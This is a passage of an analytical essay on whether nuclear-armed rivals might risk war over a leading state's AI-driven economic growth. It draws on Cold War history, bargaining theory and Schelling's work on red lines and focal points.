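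The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A year later, the US secretary of the navy publicly suggested starting a war to bring about peace, and the government disowned his speech. The head of the Air War College lost his post soon afterwards for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week. NSC 68, a major 1950 planning paper, had already rejected preventive war. It warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that the bombing might not stop the Soviet army from overrunning most of Europe.

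The idea of preventive war came up again once hydrogen bombs were in prospect. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether the United States might have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best available moment. The following year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large hydrogen-bomb arsenal. Eisenhower rejected this, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war.

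The United States had a similar debate about China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear programme or accept an American attack on it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change little and that bombing might only delay the programme. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

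The American officials who wanted to attack the Soviet Union or China feared nuclear weapons rather than falling behind in economic output. The American economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet Union's in 1950 and several times the size of China's in 1963. The best opportunity to attack came before the other side had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

### What made governments consider force?

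No government in these cases went to war, or seriously planned to, just because another country's economy was growing faster. German generals feared the army Russia would have by 1917, Japanese admirals were running out of oil, and American planners worried about Soviet and Chinese nuclear weapons. Each group also believed it would soon be too late to act, whereas Britain had no such deadline with the United States.

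An industrial explosion would make economic growth harder to separate from military threats. Russia took years to turn its growth into railways and trained soldiers, but an automated factory might switch from tractors to drones in weeks. A rival could then treat the factory itself as a military capability, as German generals treated Russia's railways. The rival might still mainly fear something more specific, such as a missile shield.

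In at most two of MacDonald and Parent's 16 cases of decline, including the Soviet Union's, did the country have nuclear weapons when its decline began. Only three of the cases began after 1945, and one of those is Britain in 1946, six years before its first nuclear test. Ma notes that Britain in 1946 and the Soviet Union in 1987 were both unusually belligerent in decline, though neither started a preventive war. MacDonald and Parent, like Brooks and Wohlforth, think nuclear weapons make retrenchment easier. Ma replies that a secure arsenal might encourage a declining power's leaders to take more risks.

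Other nuclear-armed states took risks when they were behind their rivals. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly because far fewer Soviet missiles could reach the United States than American missiles could reach the Soviet Union. China attacked Soviet border guards in 1969, after the Cultural Revolution had badly weakened it, and then sought better relations with Washington. Pakistan sent soldiers into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, when India's economy was several times larger than its own. These governments wanted security or territory, and none demanded that a richer rival stop growing.

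There is no precedent for how fast AI could widen the gap between two powers. The American economy took more than 40 years to go from parity with Britain's to 2.3 times its size. If the leader's economy doubled every year and the rival's grew by 3 per cent, the same change would take about 15 months. MacDonald and Parent classify a decline as deep if a power's share of output falls by more than four percentage points over five years. A rival that started with half of the leader's output would lose that much of its share of their combined output in less than four months.

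## When would a rival gain by risking nuclear war over growth?

History alone can't settle premise 5, because no declining power has faced a rival whose economy doubled every year. Bargaining theory, which treats war as a failed negotiation, suggests that a rival would rarely gain by starting a nuclear war to stop the leader's growth, but could sometimes gain by risking one.

### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

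War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to accept a settlement that reflects the war's likely outcome than to fight. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that many standard explanations of war overlook this. A declining state may well prefer fighting now to fighting later, but that doesn't explain why the rising state fails to offer enough concessions to prevent the war. The rising state has good reason to offer them, because it doesn't want a war while it is still weak.

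Fearon concludes that preventive war between rational states results from a commitment problem, the inability to make binding promises, rather than from unequal growth itself. Suppose an AI leader offered a tenth of its yearly output to its rival in return for being left alone. The rival might end up far richer than it could by fighting. But the leader would need to keep paying only as long as the rival could hurt it, and the rival would know this from the start.

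Secrecy can also prevent a deal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side's chances were about even. The Japanese knew more about how good their army was, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, and if the Japanese had explained how they planned to win, they might have lost the war.

An AI leader's rival would have trouble showing how much it feared the leader's growth. Every rival would like the leader to slow down, so even one that wasn't very worried might claim to be desperate. Fearon notes that a state may be able to prove its resolve only by creating a real risk of war.

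### When would a declining state fight?

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A declining state that fights now gets a chance of winning whatever the war doesn't destroy. If it waits, it can count on at most all of today's benefits plus the discounted value of fighting later, when it will be weaker. It fights if fighting now is worth more.

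Suppose a leader and its rival have one unit of benefits to divide in each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit in the next period is worth 0.9 today, so the whole future stream (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) is worth 10. War destroys 20 per cent of the stream and the winner takes the rest. If the rival has an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4

If the rival's chance of winning drops to 0.05 in the next period, fighting then will be worth 0.4, or 0.36 today. Even if the leader hands over the whole of today's unit, waiting is worth only 1.36, so the rival fights now. If its chance drops only to 0.45, waiting is worth 4.24 and the rival doesn't fight. The table also includes a war that destroys 95 per cent of the stream.

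| Share destroyed by war | Rival's chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 4 | 1.36 | War |
| 20% | 0.45 | 4 | 4.24 | Peace |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.02 | Peace |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.20 | Peace |

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in ten equal steps, the rival would do better at every step by waiting than by fighting, even if war destroyed only 20 per cent.

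In the last two rows, the rival and the leader can destroy each other's cities. An even chance of winning such a war is worth a quarter of a unit to the rival, less than it can have today by staying at peace.

However, the peaceful result depends on how quickly power shifts and on who has the stronger bargaining position. If each period lasts a month instead of a year, a discount factor of 0.99 represents about the same patience. The stream is then worth 100 units, and a war that destroys 95 per cent of it is worth 2.5 to the rival. If the rival's chance of winning falls to 0.05 within a month, waiting is worth only about 1.25, so the rival fights.

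This calculation follows Powell's later chapter, in which the rising state makes every offer and can push the other down to what it would get by fighting. In his 2006 article, Powell allows the rising state to promise more, up to everything beyond what it could secure for itself by fighting. The two versions give the same results for the four cases in the table but very different results for the monthly case. There, under the 2006 version, the leader would get so little from a nuclear war that it could credibly promise the rival up to 95 of the 100 units to avoid one, compared with the 2.5 the rival would get by fighting.

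A nuclear rival therefore has little reason to fight early if it expects its deterrent to still give it bargaining power after the leader outgrows it. In the 2006 version, a very patient rival fights early only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys 20 per cent, the fall has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points.

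Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't require any shift in power. A state may be able to deter its enemy indefinitely but find paying for deterrence worse than the expected damage from a war to remove the threat. In his 1953 memo about preventive war, Eisenhower worried that the expense of permanent deterrence would drive the United States either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". A poor rival that had to keep its missiles hidden from a leading state that kept getting richer could face the same problem. But cheap decoys would help it, and a nuclear war would do it far more harm than the spending it avoided.

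The evidence for Powell's condition is limited. In his later chapter, Powell accepts that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, which readers may find implausible. His strongest statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. This supports the logic of the condition but is weak evidence about nuclear powers.

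Wars are harder to use as a test because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, researchers need to know what leaders expected as well as what happened. The standard models also imply that rising states should avoid war, since waiting improves their position. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as rising states that fought anyway.

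### Risking a war instead of starting one

Brinkmanship lets a rival threaten the leader without intending to start a war. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. A threat to jump is hard to believe, because the climber who jumps would die too. But if the ground is loose and the wind is gusty, one climber can frighten the other just by moving closer to the edge. A nuclear power can frighten its opponent in a similar way by putting its forces on alert.

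A simple calculation shows how much risk would be worth running. Suppose nuclear war would cost the rival C and domination by the leader would cost it L. If growth goes unchecked, domination follows with probability q, so doing nothing has an expected cost of qL. Making the threat creates a risk r of nuclear war. If the two sides avoid war, the threat works with probability s and the leader stops growing. Otherwise growth continues and the rival faces the same expected cost as before. The threat therefore has an expected cost of

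rC + (1 − r)(1 − s)qL

This is less than qL only if r is below

sqL / (C − (1 − s)qL)

With C set at 1, other losses are measured relative to nuclear war. If domination would be half as bad as nuclear war (L = 0.5) and the threat has an even chance of working (s = 0.5), whether a rival gains by risking war depends mainly on how likely domination is.

| Rival's belief | q | L | s | Highest risk worth running |
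|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domination is fairly likely | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Domination is unlikely | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Domination is as bad as nuclear war | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Domination would be a modest loss | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| The threat will probably fail | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2% |

The first row is alarming because the rival thinks it will probably escape domination and that nuclear war would be twice as bad as domination, yet it could still gain by accepting a one-in-nine chance of nuclear war. The risks in the table are upper limits, so the rival would prefer to succeed at a lower risk.

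The rival also has to count the risk of nuclear war over the whole crisis, not just one alert. A 1 per cent risk each month adds up to 11 per cent in just under a year, and the leader's economy might double in that time. The rival would also need any pause to last, because each time the leader resumed growing, perhaps after six months, the rival would have to threaten it again and accept a new risk of war.

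The leader also has a limit on the risk of war it will accept. If continued growth matters 5 per cent as much to the leader as avoiding nuclear war, it would give way once the risk rose above 5 per cent, and a rival willing to run an 11 per cent risk could win. If growth matters 20 per cent as much, the leader would hold out longer than that rival. In other work on nuclear crises, Powell similarly measures a state's resolve by the highest risk it will run rather than give in.

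Neither side would know the other's limit, so both might keep raising the risk, each hoping the other was about to yield. The leader might agree to a short pause fairly easily, since a pause would only delay its gains. It would resist a permanent halt much more strongly, but only a lasting halt would remove the rival's fear.

### What would change the risk a rival accepts?

A rival's estimate of q depends partly on how the leader has treated weaker states. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. The declining state responds with limited containment, which gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly. The rising state's cooperation is then better evidence of good intentions, so the declining state forgoes preventive war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war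 is rational only when the declining state knows the two sides' aims are incompatible.

By this logic, a leader that had left weak neighbours alone would face less risk than one that had seized their mines. But an industrial explosion might give it only a few years to build a record of restraint. Its rival would also have to judge whether the leader would still behave well if nuclear deterrence no longer constrained it.

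A rival that expected to lose its arsenal would probably accept more risk. Without its weapons it would be easier to dominate, and the leader could do worse things to it, so both q and L would rise. It would also lose the option of waiting. Suppose the leader has a one in eight chance of being hostile, and a hostile leader would dominate the rival with probability 0.4, which makes q 0.05. If the arsenal will still work in two years, the rival can wait to find out whether the leader is hostile, and seven times in eight it will never need to make a threat, but a rival whose arsenal will be useless by then has to decide while it still knows very little.

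The leader might also want to strike first. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Powell shows that this follows the same rule as preventive war, because a state that waits gives its opponent the advantage of striking first.

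For very patient states, a war that destroys 20 per cent of the benefits becomes unavoidable if striking first rather than being struck first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys 95 per cent, no first-strike advantage is large enough to make it unavoidable. Growth that let the leader disarm its rival would be especially dangerous because it would make a first strike more effective and the war less destructive for the leader.

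Hope of catching up lowers q, because a rival that expects to copy the leader's robots doesn't expect to stay weak. In Powell's first model, that hope also raises the value of waiting. Soviet leaders hoped to catch up, but an AI leader that hoarded its technology would deprive its rivals of that hope.

Regime type affects how much rulers personally stand to lose. Powell models a state with two factions, where winning a war improves the ruling faction's chance of staying in power. The ruling faction may choose war even though peace could have left both factions better off, because the other faction can't promise to share the benefits fairly once it takes over. War is more likely when losing power means losing nearly everything.

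A dictator who expected the leader to overthrow him might therefore consider domination as bad as nuclear war, which would raise the highest risk worth running to 25 per cent in the example above. An elected president who could retire safely would have less to lose personally, though voters might care a great deal about their country's independence. But nuclear war would leave a dictator little to rule, so he too would have reason to be careful.

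### Fear and uncertainty during an AI takeoff

In the essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt applies Fearon's theory to a period when AI-automated research greatly speeds up technological change. He describes two dangers. The first is "fundamental instability", where no peaceful arrangement exists that all sides have reason to keep. One of his examples is a state that will soon be far stronger than everyone else and can't credibly promise not to disempower them. The second is "failure to navigate", where such an arrangement exists but leaders don't find it in time, perhaps because they misunderstand their position or hold out for terms they wrongly consider fair.

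Cotton-Barratt expects rapid change to make most of Fearon's causes of war worse. Commitments now hold largely because states expect to suffer later for breaking them, and a state far enough ahead could escape punishment. States would also have more secrets worth hiding. He adds causes outside Fearon's rational model, including stress, national pride, and dictators who come to think AI will let them rule without anyone's support.

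Fearon's third possible cause of war is a dispute over something the two sides can't divide. Both he and Cotton-Barratt consider this cause less important. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a state that opposes anyone building powerful AI while others are determined to build it. Powell argues that such disputes are really commitment problems, since both sides would do better to draw lots than to fight if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

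Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate how likely war is, but he considers the danger comparable to that from misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule. He also points out that not knowing whether a takeoff would raise or lower the risk is still a reason to worry. If it were equally likely to multiply the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten or divide it by ten, the average risk would be about five times today's. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also uses Fearon's theory and describes the risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence as significant.

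These arguments apply better to a rival that fears for its survival or its arsenal than to one that merely dislikes becoming relatively poor. A commitment problem explains why the two sides might fail to reach a deal, but the rival would still have to consider being dominated bad enough to justify some risk of nuclear war.

A rival could be more willing to take that risk if it is unsure what the leader is building. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. In their model, peace lasts if everyone can see those investments, because the threat of preventive war deters states from making them. If a state can hide them, it may try to build up its strength before its opponents can respond. Its opponents know this and may attack on suspicion alone. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons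 programmes that turned out not to exist, fits this pattern.

An industrial explosion would combine both conditions. Rivals could see the leader's factories, but not how soon those factories could build a missile shield. Even full visibility might not prevent war. In Debs and Monteiro's model it does, because a state won't start a build-up that it knows would provoke an attack. But a leader with its own nuclear weapons might reasonably doubt that anyone would attack it over a factory, and keep building.

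### Do leaders think this way?

The calculation requires only that leaders accept more risk when they fear domination more, not that they can tell an 11 per cent risk from a 1 per cent one. Heads of government don't multiply q by L, and their decisions depend on advisers, pride and incomplete intelligence. But they do sometimes estimate the odds of nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

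Their mistakes could make them more or less willing to risk war than the formula suggests. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but are far less certain whether losing an AI race would be so bad. That would make them more cautious. But psychologists have often found that people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a government in decline is trying to avoid a loss.

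Leaders also can't choose a precise level of risk. An alert that a rival considers a 1 per cent risk might be far more dangerous if it coincides with a false alarm or involves an overconfident submarine commander. A careful government would stay well below the highest risk it was willing to accept, but one that trusted its estimates too much could exceed that limit without realising it.

A threat over growth might also be hard to believe. A rival that warns against invasion can point to its border as the line the leader must not cross. Growth is gradual, and if the rival tolerated the first three doublings, the leader would wonder why the fourth was worth a nuclear war. The rival could also end the crisis at any time by backing down, so the leader might wait for it to do so.

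Judging by past threats, the rival has little reason to expect success. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 attempts to compel other states with military threats, and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. A rival that expected a one-in-ten chance of success would accept a risk of nuclear war of about 2 per cent, even if it thought it was fairly likely to be dominated.

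The leader's disbelief in the rival's threat makes a crisis less likely only if the rival knows that the leader won't give way. If the rival expects the leader to back down and the leader thinks the rival is bluffing, each may let the danger grow while waiting for the other to stop. The rival would be more credible if it objected to one visible step, such as the first launches of a missile shield, than if it told the leader to stop getting richer.

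## Where would a rival draw the line?

Economic growth gives a rival no obvious moment to threaten nuclear war, because no single month of growth makes an economy dangerous. Even an economy that doubles every year grows by only about 6 per cent a month.

A threat is easiest to believe when both sides can see the line, crossing it takes a definite act, and what it protects is worth risking war over. Economic growth meets these conditions poorly. American statisticians publish their first estimate of national output about a month after each quarter ends, then revise it for years. If output doubled every year, the economy would be about 15 per cent larger than the first estimate by the day it was published. A country that builds factories on its own land also breaks no treaty, so its rival has no rule to enforce.

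### Focal points

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such an answer a focal point, meaning an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. He also asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies that had to divide a map without talking or fighting. Twenty-eight drew their line exactly along the map's river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines.

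Schelling thought enemies could limit a war in the same way. In the Second World War the two sides largely kept to a tacit agreement not to use poison gas. Both could recognise a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. He concluded that tacit limits have to differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree.

One stage of growth differs from the next almost entirely in degree. Half of world output might stand out as a line, since Schelling noticed that negotiators often settle on equal shares or simple percentages just because they are conspicuous. It also has some real importance if Davidson is right that a bloc with more than half could outgrow everyone else by withholding its technology. But nothing changes on the day the leader passes 50 per cent. In Schelling's example, a negotiator who has been demanding 60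 per cent can make a stand at 50, but if he accepts 49 his opponent will expect him to keep retreating. Similarly, a rival that had let the leader reach 51 per cent would find it hard to explain why it would risk war at 55.

### Advancing in small steps

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling suggests that a child invented the tactic of advancing by small steps. A child whose parents forbid him to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts wading, and no step seems large enough to punish. This is usually called salami tactics, because the state takes what it wants in thin slices. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), each slice is a fait accompli, in which a state changes the situation without its adversary's consent and leaves the adversary to accept the change or try to reverse it. A slice is alarming because it could lead to further gains.

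The political scientist Dan Altman argues that states often get their way by fait accompli. In his 2018 talk *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, an armed robber can shoot a man and take his wallet, demand it at gunpoint, or grab it and bet that the man won't fight to get it back. The last option is a fait accompli, and it doesn't require a believable threat. In his 2015 thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, which covers land grabs since 1918, Altman finds that states gained territory this way far more often than by forcing another state to hand it over. Two-thirds of the grabs targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. Of the 36 island seizures he counts, only the one in the Falklands in 1982 led to war.

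China's artificial islands in the South China Sea show how a threat can come too late. Chinese dredgers added about 13 square kilometres of land to disputed reefs, mostly between 2013 and 2015. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, the incoming American secretary of state, said China had to stop building and would lose access to the islands. China had already built most of them by then, and it kept them. Altman uses the case to argue that analysts pay too much attention to threats and too little to what each side can do unilaterally.

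A rival that objects to a finished factory, like one that objects to a finished island, has to destroy it or put up with it. But the leader would be building on its own land and might not realize it was testing a rival's limits. Past island grabs could also make the leader overconfident, because a grab ends once the state holds the island, while an economy can keep growing, and each doubling adds as much output as all the earlier growth combined.

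### What would "stop growing" mean?

A demand to stop growing is a form of compellence, which needs a deadline. Schelling points out that the deadline must be long enough for the other side to comply but short enough that it can't ignore the demand. During the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow had about 48 hours to decide whether its ships would test the American blockade, and it could turn them back by radio. No government could halt an automated economy in 48 hours, but if the rival allowed a year, the economy would double before the deadline.

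It is also unclear what the leader would have to do. When a country objects to spy flights over its territory, Schelling says, "none at all" is an obvious demand. But demanding zero growth would be extreme, since even today's economies grow by a few per cent a year. The rival would probably have to pick a growth limit between 2 and 100 per cent, and no number in that range stands out. The leader could also obey selectively, for example by making fewer robots and more fixed machinery.

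The leader would also need some assurance that more demands wouldn't follow. In Schelling's example, a person who obeys an order to move back a mile has to believe that he won't be ordered to move back another. A leader that agreed to stop at ten times its rival's output might reasonably expect a later demand to shrink to five times. Obeying would also be humiliating, because nobody would believe that the leader had planned to close its factories anyway.

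### Comparing the possible lines

A rival could avoid some of these problems by choosing something more specific than growth. The table compares eight possible lines.

| Possible line | Can both sides see it? | Is there a definite moment? | What is at stake for the rival? | When would the leader cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of world output | Roughly, and late | No | Rank and influence | Early |
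| Ten times the rival's output | Roughly, and late | No | Rank and influence | Early for China; already crossed for Russia |
| A level of electricity or number of robots | Electricity yes, robots poorly | No | Little directly | Depends on the number |
| Fully automated weapons production | Poorly | Only on paper | Ability to win a conventional war | Before the weapons pile up |
| Missile defence in space | Launches yes, payloads less well | Yes, if the limit is zero | Its nuclear deterrent | Before the shield works |
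| Mass launches into space | Yes | No | Future resources, safety of its satellites | While space industry still depends on Earth |
| Serious environmental harm | Slowly | No | Harvests and coastal cities | Late |
| Seizure of the rival's territory | Yes | Yes | A vital interest | Perhaps never |

A ratio of output is a worse place to draw the line than it looks, because it depends on how economists compare prices. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is about a third larger than the American one. The two measures differ by a factor of two, so if American output doubled every year, the United States would reach ten times China's output about a year later by the adjusted measure.

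Electricity is easier to check, since satellites can photograph power stations and solar farms. But Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises American policy on Iran, and Cold War arms debates before it, for favouring tangible indicators. He argues that during the Cold War this drew attention away from what the Soviet Union wanted. A rival of the AI leader might likewise count robots because it can't observe the leader's intentions.

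"Fully automated" weapons production would be a hard line to draw, because a drone factory with three workers is nearly as dangerous as one with none, and inspectors would have to go inside to tell them apart. Everyone can see rocket launches, but they already happen somewhere in the world nearly every day, so the rival would have to decide how many more were too many.

Missile defence in space is the best place for a rival to draw the line, judged on the four tests combined. "No interceptors in orbit" is as simple a rule as "no gas", and it protects the deterrent the rival relies on for its safety. Seizure of territory is an even clearer line, but a leader that is outgrowing its rivals doesn't need to seize any.

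### What nuclear doctrines cover

Nuclear powers have published some of their red lines, and none concerns being outgrown by a rival. Russia's current doctrine, which President Putin approved in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack, reliable warning of a ballistic missile launch or a massed air attack, or strikes that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces. It also allows nuclear use against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia's 2020 policy set a higher bar, requiring that conventional aggression endanger the state's existence.

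The Russian doctrine also lists dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter, including missile defences in space and the expansion of hostile alliances. But Russia doesn't commit to using nuclear weapons over any of them, so they are closer to complaints than to red lines.

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Threatening nuclear war to stop American growth would contradict this promise. But China could easily drop the promise, or keep it and still create a dangerous crisis with conventional forces.

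American policy is looser. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The January 2026 National Defense Strategy includes a pledge that the country will never be left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. If China became the AI leader, an American president could stretch "vital interests" to cover almost anything. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is similarly open-ended, since it allows nuclear use in any catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence.

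These documents are weak evidence of what governments would do in an industrial explosion, because officials wrote them with missiles and armies in mind. But they do show that to threaten war over growth, a rival would have to announce a new red line, and the leading country would have reason to doubt one announced only after it had pulled ahead.

### Reactions to Golden Dome

The American Golden Dome programme is a small test of the best candidate. In May 2025 President Trump presented a plan for a national missile shield with interceptors in orbit. China and Russia had already called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to give it up, and North Korea warned that it could turn space into a nuclear battlefield. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder at first, calling the shield a matter for the United States to decide.

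Putin later came closer to drawing a line. In September 2025 he offered to keep observing the New START treaty's limits on long-range nuclear weapons for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, if the United States did the same. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo this effort. So he linked crossing the line to a larger Russian arsenal, and none of these governments threatened nuclear war.

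They may have been calm because the shield was years from working, as Velikhov's scientists were about Star Wars. But a rival would find it hard to decide when to stop being calm. A shield needs so many interceptors to stop even one missile that neither the first nor the hundredth in orbit makes a difference. A rival that threatened war over the first would seem hysterical, but if it waited until the shield worked, its threat would have lost most of its force. A limit of zero interceptors avoids this problem only if the rival explains in advance why it would take even one so seriously.

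### Can states draw lines around AI projects?

A related dispute concerns AI itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival's AI project that could give that rival a monopoly on power. For this to deter anyone, governments must be able to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The paper suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building dangerous new models. It also calls defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with ambiguous requirements and no final solution.

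Their clearest candidate for a line is AI research with no human involvement, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. The two differ in kind, but a laboratory could move gradually from assisted research towards full automation by having each employee supervise more AI systems. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence has an observability problem, because rivals may not be able to see a project's progress in time to act.

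Others would draw lines by international agreement. A public appeal in September 2025 called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Critics complained that its main text didn't specify the lines. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who helped to organise the appeal, answered that an accompanying list of questions gave the examples. He accepted that some proposed red lines are useless and some might do harm. Supporters want a line at AI that improves itself, because one at superintelligence would come too late.

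A line for industrial growth would be easier to monitor than one for AI, but harder to define. A government can at least describe a forbidden AI project, whereas an industrial explosion consists of ordinary mines, factories and solar farms.

### Waiting too long

If a rival can't find a good line, it may let the leader cross one after another until a threat is useless. Israel's policy on Iran's nuclear programme illustrates this risk. In an article quoted in JTA's *Israel’s ever-shifting red lines, and what’s missing from the Iran debate*, the political scientist Graham Allison describes how Iran crossed a series of Israeli lines, starting with uranium conversion and then low-level enrichment, and how Israel retreated to the next line each time. He thought this had damaged Israel's credibility.

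Schelling imagined an absurd case in which the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then went to war when it tried to take Texas. The Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because the Americans had in effect told them they could have Texas too. An AI leader could make the same complaint if a rival tolerated its early growth and then went to war over later growth.

A precise line can also suggest that other weapons work is tolerated. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) observed that American officials gave this impression about work such as designing a warhead when they singled out enrichment above 90 per cent. According to Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* (2021), Iran was enriching to 60 per cent by December 2021 and could probably have made enough material for a bomb in about a month. JINSA's *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) therefore recommended a line that was "firm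 but not overly precise", together with a record of using force against Iranian provocations.

Yet one precise line worked for a while. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran must not collect enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran kept its stock below that amount by converting some of it into another form. Inspectors measured the stock regularly, so both sides knew how close it was to the line. But Iran also installed thousands more centrifuges, which Netanyahu's line didn't cover. An AI leader could likewise stay under a limit on robots while building whatever the limit didn't cover.

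Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so their long retreat did not mean they would never act. They could wait because Iran had no nuclear weapons and its economy was hardly growing. An AI leader's rival could not count on either condition.

### Choosing a line the leader doesn't recognise

A rival that acts sooner instead risks choosing a line that the leader doesn't notice or doesn't take seriously. In autumn 1950 China tried to warn the United States not to occupy all of North Korea. Schelling writes that the Americans either missed the message, failed to understand it or didn't believe it. China then moved its army into Korea in secret and attacked. The secrecy gave China surprise, but he suggests that sending troops openly and early might have deterred the American-led forces from advancing as far north as they did.

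Governments sometimes leave their red lines vague on purpose. Wittner, in *Whose Red Lines?*, quotes Putin's April 2021 warning about Russia's red line: "Where it will be drawn, we will decide ourselves in each specific case." Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, argues that "red line" is a bad metaphor because it implies fixed limits. On this view, a rival's line might not exist until the rival is angry or frightened enough to act, so an AI leader might be unable to find it in advance.

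The war in Ukraine has made such warnings harder to judge. Western governments crossed so many of Russia's apparent lines that some commentators concluded governments could ignore the rest. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, called it irresponsible to assume that no risk of escalation remained. Both positions are hard to prove, because Russia's tolerance of earlier steps doesn't show whether it would tolerate the next one.

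The leader could not easily work out the limit for itself either. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a leader that deliberately wears a nuclear rival down with small demands, each too minor to justify a nuclear response. This strategy is difficult because the rival's decision to escalate depends on how its government sees its own survival, on domestic politics and even on personal honour. One ruler might tolerate a great deal, while another might react violently to a small provocation on a sensitive issue. A leader that was only growing would have the same difficulty, and might be less alert to it because it had made no demands.

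### Could the two sides agree on a line beforehand?

Schelling thought one side could create a focal point alone. He imagined two passengers on a plane, one of whom says that if he ever had to meet someone down there, he would go to the highest hill. The other thinks the idea is stupid, but if they later have to parachute out separately, both will go to the hill because it is the only suggestion either has heard. A rival could likewise announce early that it would treat interceptors in orbit as a threat to its survival. Even if the leader rejected the claim, it could hardly say later that it hadn't known about it.

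Announcing a line would not be enough if the leader thought the rival was bluffing. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, note that an adversary can ignore a declared line. Altman thinks tripwires often work better. The small Western garrison in West Berlin was one, because the Soviet Union couldn't have attacked it without starting a war with the United States. But a rival can't use troops as a tripwire against economic growth. It could more easily set a tripwire for a specific act, for example by stationing soldiers at a mine it feared the leader might seize.

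A treaty would go further than an announcement. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. It banned missile defences in space and limited those on the ground to a few sites, which each side could check by satellite. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

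Either side might refuse to negotiate. Schelling noted that a government may prefer to leave limits undefined, because an adversary that fears an unlimited war will be more careful. A leader might also worry that talks would give its rival a say over its economy. The leader would find a ban on interceptors easier to accept than a limit on output, since the ban would leave it free to grow. By agreeing to the ban, the rival would imply that it tolerated all other growth, much as the United States seemed to tolerate the rest of Iran's programme by drawing its line at 90 per cent enrichment. The rival may find that concession worth making to keep a working deterrent.

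## What could rivals do short of nuclear threats?

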